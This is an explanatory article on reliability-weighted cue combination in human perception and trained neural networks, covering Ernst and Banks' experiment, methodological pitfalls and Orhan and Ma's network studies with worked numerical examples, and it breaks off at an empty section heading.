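# Reliability weighting in trained neural networks as a causal test for uncertainty signals

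## Weighting noisy sources by their reliability

Reliability weighting is a rule for combining several noisy measurements of one quantity into an estimate, giving more weight to the less noisy measurements. The rule comes from statistics. Psychologists use it as a standard for judging how people combine sight and touch. Researchers who study artificial neural networks ask whether networks trained on noisy inputs follow it, and how they do so internally.

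Suppose two people measure the same table. One has a steel tape and gets 100 cm; the other has a stretchy cloth tape and gets 105 cm. Neither tape is systematically long or short, but repeated measurements scatter around the true length, with a variance (the average squared error) of 1 for the steel tape and 4 for the cloth one. Each measurement is a cue, a noisy source of information about the length. The reliability of a cue is the inverse of its noise variance, so 1 for the steel tape and 0.25 for the cloth tape. The rule gives each cue a weight equal to its share of the total reliability. With v1 and v2 for the two variances, the first cue's weight is

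w1 = (1/v1) / (1/v1 + 1/v2)

and the second cue gets the rest. Here the weights come to 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined estimate is 101 cm.

If the errors of the two tapes are independent, a weighted average of the readings has variance w1²v1 + w2²v2, and the rule gives the weights that minimize it. In the example, the minimum is 0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.8, which is lower than the variance of 1 without the cloth tape. A plain average, with weights of 0.5 each, has a variance of 1.25, which is worse than leaving the cloth tape out.

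Scarfe (2022), in *Experimentally disambiguating models of sensory cue integration*, explains that the rule assumes the cues are in the same units and have independent Gaussian noise, and that they must also be unbiased for the result to be accurate as well as precise. Combining cues often improves precision only modestly. Combining two equally reliable cues cuts the standard deviation by a factor of √2, and the benefit shrinks quickly as the cues become less equal in reliability. For the two tapes, the standard deviation falls from 1 with the steel tape alone to about 0.89 with both.

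### Reading the weights from a small disagreement

If both tapes read 100 cm, every possible pair of weights gives 100 cm, and the answer contains no information about the weights. An experimenter who wants to know them therefore makes the cues disagree a little and looks at where between them the answer lands. With s1 and s2 for the values that the two cues indicate,

w1 = (answer − s2) / (s1 − s2)

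For the tapes, an answer of 101 cm gives the 100 cm reading a weight of (101 − 105) / (100 − 105) = 0.8. Single answers are noisy, so the experimenter averages over many trials. Experimenters can use this cue-conflict method without access to the observer's internal processes, so it transfers easily from people to networks.

The conflict between the two signals has to stay small. Someone who sees an object in one place and feels it in another may reasonably conclude that there are two objects, and then averaging the signals would be wrong. *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration* (Ghosh and Butler, 2026) describes models that handle this by adding a prior probability that the two signals share a source. For the plain weighting test, Scarfe repeats the usual advice to keep the conflict at 1 to 1.5 just-noticeable differences, and never above 2.

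Bias is a more awkward problem. Suppose the steel tape reads 1.25 cm short and nobody knows it. The experimenter believes the cues indicate 100 and 105 cm, but the observer is combining 98.75 and 105 cm. The optimal combination is 100 cm, so the formula returns a weight of 1 for the steel tape, as though the observer had ignored the cloth tape. Scarfe shows that, in general, for a conflict of size Δ, a bias of −Δ × v1/v2 in the first cue removes every sign that the second cue contributed.

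An observer who never combines the cues can also produce the correct weights. Someone who reports the steel tape's reading on 80% of trials and the cloth tape's reading on the other 20% gives an average answer of 101 cm, and the formula again gives a weight of 0.8. But when the two cues agree on average, the variance of this observer's reports is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6, twice that of the optimal combination. A full test of the rule therefore checks the variance of the answers as well as the weights.

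### The vision and touch experiment

Marc Ernst and Martin Banks, then at Berkeley, made this weighting a standard test with a 2002 experiment. Four people judged the height of a raised bar, about 55 mm tall. They saw it as a random-dot stereogram, a pattern of dots that appears in depth through special glasses, and felt it between thumb and index finger through a pair of force-feedback devices. This setup let Ernst and Banks set the seen height and the felt height separately. To make vision less reliable, they shifted the dots randomly in depth, over a range of 0, 67, 133 or 200% of the 3 cm step between the bar and its background.

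The participants first picked the taller of two bars using one sense at a time. The threshold for each sense was the height difference at which they picked correctly 84% of the time, which is proportional to the standard deviation of the underlying noise. It was about 8.5% of the bar's height for touch, and for vision it rose from 4% with clean dots to 20% with the noisiest. The squared thresholds can therefore replace the variances in the weighting rule, so no parameters need to be fitted. With these rounded figures, the rule predicts that vision should get a weight of about 0.82 with clean dots and about 0.15 with the noisiest.

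The next trials used both senses. One bar in each pair had a conflict of 0, 3 or 6 mm between its seen and felt heights, in either direction. The other bar had no conflict, and its height varied. The height at which the two bars seemed equal was the "answer" in the cue-conflict formula. The four participants received no feedback, and none noticed the conflicts. The weight on vision fell as visual noise increased, close to the predicted curve, and the thresholds with both senses were also close to the prediction. Because the noise level changed at random from trial to trial, the nervous system must have set the weights within the one second that each bar was present, which a long-standing preference for one sense could not explain.

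Scarfe's analysis somewhat weakens the evidence from the thresholds. A person who relied only on the more reliable sense would have produced nearly the same thresholds at 0, 67 and 200% noise as one who weighted both senses by their reliability. The two strategies predict clearly different thresholds only at 133% noise, where vision and touch were almost equally reliable, and Ernst and Banks reported no statistics for that condition and did not state what their error bars showed. In Scarfe's simulations, an experiment with four observers, 150 trials per curve and one cue twice as noisy as the other (in standard deviation) has roughly a 25% chance of telling the strategies apart by their precision. The measured weights are better evidence against relying on one sense, which would give a weight of 0 or 1, because Ernst and Banks found an influence of both senses throughout. Switching between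 the senses is another possible strategy, but it fits the thresholds badly. The original conclusion therefore probably stands, but it depends on both the weights and the thresholds, measured in four people.

Later results are mixed. *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception* (January 2026) examines two cues to size within touch, skin contact and finger position, and reports findings consistent with reliability weighting. In *Cue combination and individual differences during weight judgements* (2025), 30 people judged how heavy objects were. Their judgements were less noisy with sight and touch together than with their better single cue, but still noisier than the rule predicts. Six of the 30 got worse with two cues.

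### From observers to networks

Ghosh and Butler divide models of cue combination into two classes. Normative models, such as the weighting rule, start from a hypothesis about how an observer should combine signals. Neural network models start from circuits that could combine the signals.

An artificial neural network consists of simple units. *Neural network models and deep learning* (Kriegeskorte and Golan, 2019) describes the usual kind, which multiplies each of its inputs by a connection weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A rectified unit, for example, outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Units between the inputs and the output form a hidden layer, and a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if the layer is large enough. In a recurrent network, activity also travels in loops, so earlier inputs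 affect the response to later ones, which a task like tracking a moving target requires.

During training, the network produces an answer, and a loss function measures how far that answer is from the correct one. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates how a small change in each connection weight would alter the loss. Each weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats over many examples.

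A connection weight is a network parameter that stays fixed after training, while a cue weight is the share of a particular answer that comes from one cue. Cue weights can still differ from trial to trial, because in a nonlinear network the influence of each cue can depend on the input.

Orhan and Ma (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback*, applied the cue-conflict method to networks of this kind. Each cue reached the network as the noisy activity of a population of input units. A gain that varied from trial to trial multiplied this activity, and a higher gain meant a more reliable cue. During training, the network received only the true value of the quantity as feedback. Orhan and Ma then gave the two populations slightly different values and estimated the cue weight from the network's output, much as Ernst and Banks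 had estimated it from people's judgements.

The transformer, the architecture behind large language models, takes in a sequence, such as the words of a text, and predicts what comes next. Its attention mechanism lets each position in the sequence draw on earlier ones. Large transformers can learn a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to their parameters, which is called in-context learning. For example, given a prompt that pairs *maison* with "house" and *chat* with "cat", OpenAI's GPT-3 could supply "dog" for *chien*. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) studied this ability with a controlled problem, in-context regression, in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* Each prompt contained numerical inputs paired with the outputs of an unknown linear function, then one new input whose output the transformer had to predict. On functions not used in training, its error was comparable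 to that of least squares, the best possible method for their noise-free examples.

When the outputs are noisy, the examples in the prompt are noisy sources. As the noise grows, a good predictor should rely less on them and more on its prior expectation, though the exact rule differs from task to task. Researchers still use the problem as a test bed. For example, *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) compares transformers with ridge regression, a form of least squares that pulls its estimates towards a prior value.

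### Right weights without an uncertainty signal

Does a trained network change how much weight it gives each cue as reliability changes from trial to trial? If so, does an uncertainty signal, meaning activity inside the network that varies with reliability, cause the change?

The phrase "from trial to trial" matters in the first question. If the steel tape were always the better one, a network could learn a fixed weight of 0.8 and match the optimum without any sensitivity to reliability. If the tapes instead swap variances at random, so that each is the better one half the time, the best fixed weight is 0.5. The variance of the answers is then 1.25, compared with 0.8 for a network that adjusts its weights on each trial. Orhan and Ma included an equal-weight model as a reference. If it had done nearly as well as the optimum, good performance on the task would not have been evidence of reliability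 weighting.

Answering yes to the first question does not settle the second, because a system can compute the right weights without a separate step for uncertainty. Ernst and Banks noted that the nervous system might calculate or learn the variances, but need not. They sketched a scheme in which two populations of neurons interact and the combined peak falls closer to that of the more sharply peaked population.

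An even simpler scheme also works, in which each tape reading arrives as a burst of pulses from neurons that each prefer a particular length. The steel tape produces 40 pulses centred on 100 cm and the cloth tape 10 pulses centred on 105 cm. Averaging the preferred lengths over all 50 pulses gives (40 × 100 + 10 × 105) / 50 = 101 cm. The steel tape's cue weight is therefore 0.8, and it would change with the pulse counts, yet the calculation never computes a variance or a weight. The number of pulses does track reliability, but it is a property of the input, and the calculation uses no further reliability signal to reach the answer.

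A trained network may do something like this, but its hidden layer could also approximate the whole function from inputs to answer directly. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, trained networks on the same kind of cue combination and examined their hidden activity. They concluded that the networks had recoded their inputs rather than reducing them to a posterior, the probability distribution over the unknown quantity given the data. They also warn against the "readout fallacy". Because the raw inputs already contain everything needed to work out the uncertainty, a powerful enough decoder can recover it even from a "copycat" layer that merely passes the inputs along. An uncertainty signal could still exist, since some part of a recoded input might set the weights, but their result makes near-optimal behaviour weak evidence for one.

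Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with brains. Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2022), in *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty*, count neural activity as functional if it causes behaviour, such as a decision that weighs sources by their uncertainty. But they acknowledge that researchers often test such claims using correlation, which has trouble separating uncertainty from its causes. For example, lowering the contrast of an image makes an observer less certain of what it shows, but it also changes the activity of neurons that respond to contrast and have nothing to do with uncertainty.

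An artificial network allows a more direct test. The experimenter can set the suspected signal to a chosen value, leave both cues unchanged, and measure the cue weight again using a small conflict between them. If the signal sets the weights, the network's answer should move towards one of the cues.

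## What an ideal estimator does in each task

The benchmark for judging a network's weights is the answer an ideal estimator would give to the same noisy input. If the goal is to minimize average squared error, that answer is the posterior mean. The posterior differs in form across tasks, and some tasks require the estimator to know much more about the noise than others.

### Two populations of neurons

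The pulse-counting scheme for the two tapes is exactly optimal for a standard model of neurons. In that model, each neuron has a preferred value of the stimulus, and its average response falls off around that value along a bell curve of width σ. The number of spikes (brief electrical pulses) it fires on a single trial follows a Poisson distribution, so the variance of the count equals its mean. The preferred values are close enough together that the population's total expected activity is the same for every stimulus.

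Each spike is evidence that the stimulus s lies near the preferred value c of the neuron that fired, and it adds −(s − c)²/2σ² to the log of the posterior. With a flat prior, meaning that every value is equally likely in advance, the log posterior is the sum of these terms plus a constant. A sum of such parabolas is another parabola, and it peaks at the average of the preferred values, counted once per spike. If neuron i prefers the value c_i and fires n_i spikes,

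estimate = Σ n_i c_i / Σ n_i

posterior variance = σ² / Σ n_i

A second population with independent noise and the same tuning width adds more spikes to both sums. Suppose one population fires 25 spikes centred on 10 and another fires 5 spikes centred on 16. The estimate is (25 × 10 + 5 × 16) / 30 = 11. If σ is 3, the variances of the two cues are 9/25 = 0.36 and 9/5 = 1.8, and the two-cue formula gives the first cue a weight of 0.83, equal to its share of the spikes. The combined variance is 9/30 = 0.3.

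Reliability here is total activity. Raising a population's gain increases its expected number of spikes and so its influence on the average. The estimator can weight the populations correctly without knowing the gain or using a separate uncertainty variable, because the gain multiplies every neuron's expected response by the same factor and does not change which stimulus best explains the spikes. Orhan and Ma credit this result to a 2006 paper by Ma, Beck, Latham and Pouget on probabilistic population codes. In such a code, the activity on a single trial represents a whole posterior, with the centre of the activity giving the estimate and the total giving the certainty. If the two populations have matching preferred values, adding their activity neuron by neuron produces a third population that encodes the combined posterior, and a later stage can use it in the same way.

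The result depends on the type of noise. If each neuron's response instead has Gaussian noise of a fixed size, whatever the gain, the ideal estimator has to multiply each population's activity by its gain before adding the two. If the gains change from trial to trial, it must first infer them from the activity, so a plain sum no longer works.

Spike counts can also fail as a measure of reliability when the noise is Poisson. Orhan and Ma describe a model of motion-sensitive neurons in which a less coherent stimulus (one with fewer dots moving together) lowers the peak of the response but raises the baseline. They set the baseline so that the average total activity stayed the same at every level of coherence. An ideal estimator then can't tell from the number of spikes which population is more reliable and has to use the shape of the activity.

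Under a flat prior, only the ratio of the reliabilities affects the estimate, but under an informative prior their overall level matters too. With σ = 3, a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 9 has the same effect as one extra spike at 0, so it moves the estimate in the example from 11 to 330/31, or about 10.6. With a fifth as many spikes, 5 at 10 and 1 at 16, a flat prior still gives 11, but the Gaussian prior gives 66/7, or about 9.4. Orhan and Ma's main cue-combination networks received weak, noisy inputs and stimuli from a limited range, where the spike average can be a poor approximation. Orhan and Ma therefore calculated the posterior mean numerically and used it as the benchmark.

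Some tasks with two noisy inputs require no reliability weighting. An observer can find where an object is relative to the head by adding the object's position relative to the eye to the eye's position in the head. With flat priors, the best estimate is the sum of the two separate estimates, however noisy either one is. Orhan and Ma included this task, but success on it is no evidence that a network weights cues by reliability.

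### Updating an estimate over time

In a sequential task, the two sources are the estimate so far and the newest observation. Let P be the variance of the current estimate, just before the observation arrives, and r the variance of the observation. The two-cue formula gives the observation a weight of

K = P / (P + r)

and the update is

new estimate = current estimate + K × (observation − current estimate)

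This is the Kalman filter, the ideal method when the quantity changes linearly and all the noise is Gaussian. K, called the Kalman gain, is the effective learning rate, which is the size of an update divided by the prediction error that caused it. It is unrelated to the gain of an input population.

Suppose r = 4. If the current estimate is fairly certain, with P = 1, then K = 1/5 = 0.2. If it is less certain, with P = 4, then K = 4/8 = 0.5. Starting from an estimate of 10, an observation of 15 moves the estimate to 11 when P = 1 and to 12.5 when P = 4. The observation, its noise and the prediction error are the same in both cases, and only the certainty of the starting estimate differs.

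Both values of K can occur while an observer measures a single unchanging quantity. Each update reduces the variance of the estimate from P to (1 − K) × P. Starting at 4, the variance falls to 2, then 1.33, then 1, and the first four learning rates are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. A network that only counted its observations could produce the same learning rates without tracking uncertainty.

When the quantity moves, a simple count no longer works, but a fixed learning rate can. In Orhan and Ma's task, the signal shrinks by 10% at each step and then receives a random push with a variance of 1. The variance of the prediction is therefore 0.81 times the variance of the last estimate, plus 1. If r stays at 4, P settles at about 2.12 and K at about 0.35, after which a network with a fixed learning rate of 0.35 would match the ideal estimator. Orhan and Ma prevented this shortcut by drawing a new input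 gain at random, between 0.3 and 3, at every step. In principle, P can then range from just above 1, after a nearly perfect observation, to about 5.3, after a long run of useless ones.

A good test therefore gives the network the same observation, with the same noise, after a clean history and after a noisy one. The ideal learning rate is higher after the noisy history. The current estimates should also match, or the experimenter should at least divide each update by its own prediction error.

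The prediction error in the formula is the observation minus the current estimate, which is the prediction for this moment and can differ from the last answer. If the last answer in Orhan and Ma's task was 10, the prediction is 9. With an observation of 14 and a K of 0.2, the prediction error is 5 and the new estimate is 9 + 0.2 × 5 = 10. An experimenter who compared the new answer with the old one would see no change and wrongly conclude that the network had ignored the observation.

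A network needs more memory for this task than for combining two cues at once. The input contains the reliability of the new observation, but the reliability of the running estimate depends on earlier inputs that are no longer present. Orhan and Ma point out that a network that tracks the posterior mean accurately must also carry forward the width of the posterior. Good performance is therefore stronger evidence of some internal trace of uncertainty here than in the two-cue task. The trace could still be part of the same activity that carries the estimate, as in a population code, in which case an experimenter would have no separate signal to remove.

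### One noise level for a whole sequence

In-context regression also requires combining noisy sources, but in its usual form the sources within a prompt are all equally noisy. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which each output is a linear function of the inputs plus Gaussian noise. The function's coefficients have a standard normal prior. All the examples in a sequence share one noise variance v, though v can differ between sequences.

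If v is known, the ideal estimator is ridge regression. It chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared errors plus v times the sum of the squared coefficients. For a function with a single slope and no intercept, the solution is

slope = Σ xy / (Σ x² + v)

Ordinary least squares is the same formula without v in the denominator. Including v shrinks the slope towards its prior value of 0, and shrinks it more when the data are noisier.

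Suppose two examples both have an input of 1, with outputs of 2 and 6. Least squares gives a slope of 8/2 = 4. Ridge regression gives 8/3, or about 2.67, with v = 1, and 8/6, or about 1.33, with v = 4. The estimate depends on the outputs only through their sum, so both examples have the same influence at every noise level. Shared noise changes the balance between the data and the prior, but not the relative weight of the examples. A transformer that does this task perfectly has learned to shrink its estimates, which is a form of reliability weighting, but it may not be able to tell a reliable example from an unreliable one.

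Even shrinkage often makes little difference. When there are many examples and the inputs have a variance of 1, Vladymyrov and colleagues note that the ridge solution is roughly the least squares solution multiplied by n/(n + v), where n is the number of examples and v is the noise variance. The noise therefore matters only when v is not tiny compared with n. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) uses 50 examples and a noise variance of 0.04, so the factor is 50/50.04 and the ideal shrinkage is less than 0.1%. Its training target is the least squares answer, which has no shrinkage, so nothing in that task rewards a transformer for tracking noise.

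When all the training sequences have the same noise level, a transformer can also learn one fixed amount of shrinkage. The proper test varies the noise between sequences and compares the transformer with ridge regression that assumes a constant v. Vladymyrov and colleagues include this constant-v regression among their baselines. This baseline has the same role as the equal-weight model in cue combination.

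### A noise level for each example

If every example has its own known noise variance v_i, the ideal estimator is weighted least squares with a prior. For a single slope with a standard normal prior,

slope = Σ (x_i y_i / v_i) / (1 + Σ x_i² / v_i)

The 1 in the denominator is the reliability of the prior. If the output of 2 has a variance of 1 and the output of 6 has a variance of 4, again with an input of 1 for both, the slope is (2/1 + 6/4) / (1 + 1/1 + 1/4) = 3.5/2.25, or about 1.56.

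The noise affects this calculation in two ways. It sets the relative weights of the examples, here 0.8 and 0.2, which would give a slope of 2.8 without a prior. It also determines how much the data count relative to the prior, which multiplies the slope by 1.25/2.25 to give 1.56.

Swapping the two noise levels separates these effects. If the output 2 has variance 4 and the output 6 has variance 1, the ideal slope is (0.5 + 6) / 2.25, or about 2.89. The total reliability of the data is unchanged, so the amount of shrinkage is too. A ridge estimator with the same total reliability but equal weights would use a shared variance of 1.6 and give 8/3.6, or about 2.22, both before and after the swap. A transformer that used only the overall noise level of its prompt would also give the same estimate in both cases.

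The experimenter has to keep the inputs fixed during such a test, because how informative an example is about the slope depends on its input x as well as its noise variance v. Each example adds x²/v to the reliability of the slope estimate, so an output measured at an input of 2 with a noise variance of 4 is as informative as one measured at an input of 1 with a variance of 1.

Some example weights help define the quantity to be estimated rather than indicate reliability. *Tabular Foundation Models for Weighted Regression and Classification* (2026) studies in-context learners that receive weighted examples and whose target is the weighted conditional mean. In reliability weighting, the quantity to be estimated is the same whatever the weights, and good weights only make the estimate more precise.

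### Inferring the noise from the data

So far we have assumed that the noise variances are known. In most regression tasks, the estimator has to infer them from the residuals, the gaps between the outputs and a fitted function. The fit and the noise estimate depend on each other, so the estimator has to infer both together. For a shared noise level, the ideal estimate is an average of the ridge solutions for all possible noise levels, weighted by the probability of each level given the data.

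Suppose the shared variance is either 1 or 4, with equal prior probability. Outputs of 2 and 6 at the same input are about 100 times as probable with a variance of 4 as with a variance of 1, so the ideal slope is about 1.35, close to the 1.33 that would be correct if the variance were known to be 4. Vladymyrov and colleagues say the general problem has no obvious closed-form solution, so researchers must compute a benchmark numerically or use a good approximation.

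Inferring the noise also complicates the cue-conflict method. If the noise is known, shifting one output by a small amount changes the ideal estimate in proportion, and the size of that change shows the output's weight. But if the noise has to be inferred, the shift also changes the residuals, and a large disagreement makes the data look noisier and so increases the shrinkage. The experimenter therefore has to keep the shift small compared with the noise or recalculate the ideal answer for the altered prompt.

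An ideal estimator can infer a shared noise level fairly well from many examples. With 50 examples and two fitted coefficients, the residuals give the variance with a typical error of about 20%. If each example has its own unknown variance, the estimator has only one residual from which to estimate each variance. Even if that residual's squared error were measured perfectly, it would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 times the variance it estimates.

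Suppose the estimator has only two outputs, 2 and 6, and knows that one has a variance of 1 and the other a variance of 4, but not which is which. With a flat prior on the slope, the values do not help to identify the noisier output, so the best estimate is their average, 4. With the standard normal prior, a slope near 6 is so implausible that the 6 is about 200 times more likely than the 2 to be the noisier output. The ideal estimate is again about 1.56, the same as if the noise levels were labelled. An estimator can therefore give an example the correct low weight just because its value is surprising, with no other information about its reliability. A test of sensitivity to reliability should use outputs that are about equally plausible.

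To do better, the estimator needs some structure that lets it pool residuals, such as several examples coming from the same source or noise that depends on the input. *Experimental Designs for Heteroskedastic Variance* (Weltz, Fiez and colleagues, 2023) studies the second case ("heteroskedastic" means that the noise variance differs between observations). Their method fits the linear function to half of the observations, then computes squared residuals for the other half and fits the noise variance to them as a function of the input. Splitting the data keeps the errors of the two fits independent. In their analysis, the number of observations needed to estimate the variances to a given accuracy grows with the square of the number of input dimensions, compared with the fourth power for a method that estimates the noise separately at each of a set of chosen inputs. In their setting, the experimenter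 can choose which inputs to measure, whereas a transformer has to work with the examples in its prompt. Inferring noise levels from a short prompt may therefore be harder still, and poor weighting there could come from a lack of data as easily as from an inability to use reliability.

### Rules that resemble the ideal

An estimator can follow a simpler rule and still look ideal under some conditions. The table gives the variance of the answers under four rules, for two unbiased cues that agree on average. In the switching rule, the estimator reports one cue at a time, choosing each with probability equal to its ideal weight.

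| Rule | Cue variances 1 and 1 | Cue variances 1 and 4 | Cue variances 1 and 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability weighting | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 1.25 | 4.25 |
| More reliable cue only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Switching | 1.00 | 1.60 | 1.88 |

Equal weighting is ideal when the cues are equally reliable, so a test that distinguishes it from ideal weighting needs cues with very unequal reliability, and each cue must be the more reliable one in some trials. In a sequential task, equal weighting means a learning rate of 0.5 at every step. This rate is ideal whenever P equals r, as in the example where both are 4, but not when P is 1.

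Distinguishing a network that combines cues from one that follows only the more reliable cue requires cues of similar reliability, where combining helps most. With variances of 1 and 16, the ideal weight on the more reliable cue is 0.94, which is hard to tell from the weight of 1 that results from following that cue alone. Scheller and Nardini (2023), in *Correctly establishing evidence for cue combination via gains in sensory precision*, warn that for badly matched cues the largest possible benefit of combining can be smaller than the measurement error.

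Scheller and Nardini also found a mistake in how most studies test for that benefit. Suppose that half of a group have a variance of 1 for sight and 4 for touch, the other half have the reverse, and everyone uses only their better sense. The average variance across the group is 2.5 for sight alone and 2.5 for touch alone, but 1 when both are available, which wrongly suggests that people combined the senses. In their simulations, comparing two-cue performance with performance on the cue that was better for the group as a whole produced false positives in up to 100% of experiments. Comparing it with performance on each person's own better cue kept the rate below 5%. The same mistake is possible with a single network if a researcher pools trials in which the better cue changes and compares the pooled performance with that for either cue alone. The researcher should make the comparison separately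 at each pair of noise levels.

A close correlation between predicted and measured weights is not enough to show that observers combine both cues either. Scarfe simulated groups of observers who either weighted both cues or used only the better one, then compared their data with the predictions of both rules. With more observers and more trials, the typical share of variance explained rose to about 0.7 or 0.8, even when the predictions came from the wrong rule. Both rules predict that answers move towards a cue as it becomes more reliable, so the correlation mostly reflects this shared prediction.

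Switching between the tapes gave the ideal average answer but twice the ideal variance, and the ratio is the same in every column of the table. A conflict between the cues makes the difference larger. With cue variances of 1 and 4 and a conflict of 5, the switching observer's variance rises from 1.6 to 5.6, while the ideal observer's stays at 0.8. The shape of the distribution also helps distinguish the two observers. *Numerosity Perception in Peripheral Vision* notes that an observer who takes a weighted average should produce a single Gaussian distribution of answers. Switching produces a mixture of two Gaussians, although the small conflicts that experimenters prefer may not separate them enough to show two peaks.

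Another option is to fit a model that allows both strategies. *Different types of uncertainty in multisensory perceptual decision making* did this for people and estimated an average switching probability of about 0.2 in each of two datasets. This makes pure switching unlikely, but it does not rule out some switching.

Experimenters can test a network more directly. A trained network with no randomness of its own always gives the same answer to the same input, so any switching between cues has to depend on that input. For example, the network might follow whichever population happened to fire more spikes on that trial. When the two gains are similar, either population could fire more on a given trial, and the average over trials would look like a smooth weighting. To distinguish switching from weighting, the experimenter can take one exact input pattern, shift the value carried by one cue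 very slightly and see how far the answer moves. If the network weights the cues, the answer moves part of the way. If it picks one cue, the answer follows the shift completely or not at all, except at the point where the choice flips.

A fixed bias is easier to deal with, because comparing conflicts in opposite directions cancels it, provided the bias is the same in both. In the tape example, an unnoticed error of −1.25 cm in the steel tape kept the combined answer at 100 cm and hid the influence of the cloth tape. If the experimenter now changes the cloth reading from 105 cm to 95 cm, the answer becomes 0.8 × 98.75 + 0.2 × 95 = 98 cm. A 10 cm change in the cloth reading has changed the answer by 2 cm, so the cloth tape has a weight of 0.2.

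It does not cancel an error that changes with the noise, such as the bias a prior causes when a cue is weak. To avoid this problem, Orhan and Ma compared the network's answer with the ideal estimate from each cue alone on that trial, instead of with the true stimulus values. They also used much higher gains for this test than in their main simulations, because at low gains the ideal combination is not a simple weighted average, so a single cue weight cannot describe it.

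## Small networks trained to combine two cues

Orhan and Ma asked whether an ordinary network would learn to weight cues by reliability without having the rule built in. Earlier models of the same computation had hand-designed connections or were trained on explicitly probabilistic objectives. Their network had two populations of 50 input units, a hidden layer of 200 rectified units, and one output unit that took a weighted sum of the hidden activity. On each training trial, both populations responded to the same stimulus with Poisson noise. Each population's gain could be 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 or 1.25, and all 25 pairs occurred equally often. The network was trained only to reduce the squared difference between its output and the true stimulus.

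### Why the true value is enough

Suppose a certain pattern of input spikes occurs many times in training, and the true stimulus is 10 on half of those trials and 12 on the other half. An answer of 10 has an average squared error of 2, and an answer of 11 has an average squared error of 1. In general, if the true values that go with a pattern have mean m and variance V, an answer a has an average squared error of

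(a − m)² + V

The network's output cannot change V, so its best output is m, the posterior mean. When the first population fires many spikes and the second only a few, the true stimulus tends to lie closer to the value that the first one indicates. The posterior mean therefore weights the cues correctly, so a network that learns to output it also learns the right weights. Exact spike patterns rarely repeat, but the network can generalize from similar ones.

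Orhan and Ma agree that this outcome is unsurprising for a network with enough units and data. A referee quoted in Nature Communications' *Peer Review File* thought it would not surprise most people who work with neural networks. But the argument does not determine how many units or examples are enough, or how the network will respond to patterns that never occur in training, including those that conflicting cues produce.

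Orhan and Ma scored their networks by fractional error, the percentage by which a network's root mean squared error exceeds that of the posterior mean. If the ideal error is 2 and the network's is 2.2, the fractional error is 10%. Their reference model estimated each cue ideally but then gave both equal weight. The trained networks performed close to the ideal and far better than the reference model. A reviewer asked for results for separate gain combinations, because the pooled results did not show whether the network handled relative reliability correctly. Orhan and Ma added a plot for each of the 25 gain pairs, and the network did well across them.

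### Unseen pairs of gains

In a harder test, Orhan and Ma trained the network on only 50 examples, with only two pairs of gains, (5, 5) and (25, 25). They then tested it on all 25 pairs that can be made from 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. In training, the two cues were equally reliable apart from chance differences in their spike counts, so a plain average was almost ideal. In the test, the ideal weight on the first cue was 0.83 for a pair such as (25, 5). The fractional error was 10.9%.

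The 10.9% figure is less impressive than it looks, because a network that estimated each cue perfectly but ignored reliability would have scored slightly better. At these high gains, each cue's variance is roughly proportional to 1/gain, so the effect of weighting the cues equally is easy to calculate. Equal weights raise the error by 34% when one gain is five times the other, by 6% when it is twice the other, and not at all when the two are equal. Over all 25 pairs, the increase is about 9%.

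The cue-conflict results are much better evidence. Orhan and Ma gave the two populations different stimuli and worked out the weight on the first cue. As the ratio of the gains increased from 1/5 to 5, this weight rose much as the ideal weight does. Equal weighting would have kept it at 0.5. The conflicts were as large as twice the length of the interval from which the first stimulus was drawn. The network had trained only on cues that agreed, so it had not learned to keep the cues separate even when they conflicted this much.

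It is surprising that a network can learn to generalise to other gains from 50 examples with matched gains. A network of the size used in the main simulations has about 20,400 parameters, so the examples don't determine how it behaves at other gains. Orhan and Ma offer two explanations. First, the ideal answer stays the same when both gains change by the same factor, so part of the test resembles the training. Second, performance on the rest of the test depends on the network's inductive bias, its tendency to favour some behaviours over others outside its training data.

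That bias might help because, with inputs like these, ideal weighting is simpler to compute than equal weighting. Under the formula for averaging spikes, ideal weighting adds the two populations together and divides once by the total number of spikes. Equal weighting needs a separate division for each population before it can average the two results.

The test was also mostly interpolation. Every gain lay between 5 and 25, and the two gains summed to between 10 and 50, as they had in training, so only their ratio was new. Because the ideal answer varies smoothly, a network that fits well at both ends of a range will often be roughly right in the middle.

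Extrapolation is harder for a rectified network. Multiplying all the input activity by a larger and larger factor eventually stops hidden units from switching on or off, and from then on the output changes linearly with the factor. The ideal answer stays constant, so the network's answer must drift away from it unless the slope is zero. A test at gains of (100, 100) could therefore expose a network that had only learned a good approximation over its training range, and experiments in 2025 did find failures of extrapolation.

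Another of Orhan and Ma's tasks came closer to a test of this kind. The network had to sort orientations into two overlapping categories, and the ideal boundary between them depended on the noise. It was trained only at a gain of 4.2 and still did well at gains from 0.37 to 4, so it extrapolated to noisier inputs. But the task had only one cue, so there were no cue weights to measure.

### When the spike count says nothing about reliability

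Pooling the spikes fails in the motion-coherence version of the task, where the average spike count is the same at every coherence. Suppose the preferred directions are spread evenly around 0 and the stimulus is 10. At a coherence of 1, the average preferred direction of the spikes is 10. At a coherence of 0.5, half the spikes come from the uniform baseline and average 0, so the overall average is 5. Pooling the spikes from one population at each coherence therefore gives 7.5 instead of 10. The network has to discount the baseline spikes as well as weight the cues.

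In another version, based on neurons that respond to speed, contrast changes the neurons' preferred speeds as well as the strength of their responses. With Orhan and Ma's parameters, cutting the contrast from 1 to 0.1 lowers each neuron's preferred speed, and its peak response above baseline, by about a quarter. A network that decoded the activity the same way at every contrast would make systematic errors in estimating speed.

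Networks trained on each version came close to the ideal. This is stronger evidence of flexible learning than the main experiment, because the solution is no longer simply to pool spikes. But the evidence does not cover every possible input. A referee pointed out that some neurons might represent a stimulus's mean and others its variance, or activity might represent samples from a distribution. According to the Nature Communications file, Orhan and Ma had tested neither scheme and softened their claim.

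### How much of the network has to learn

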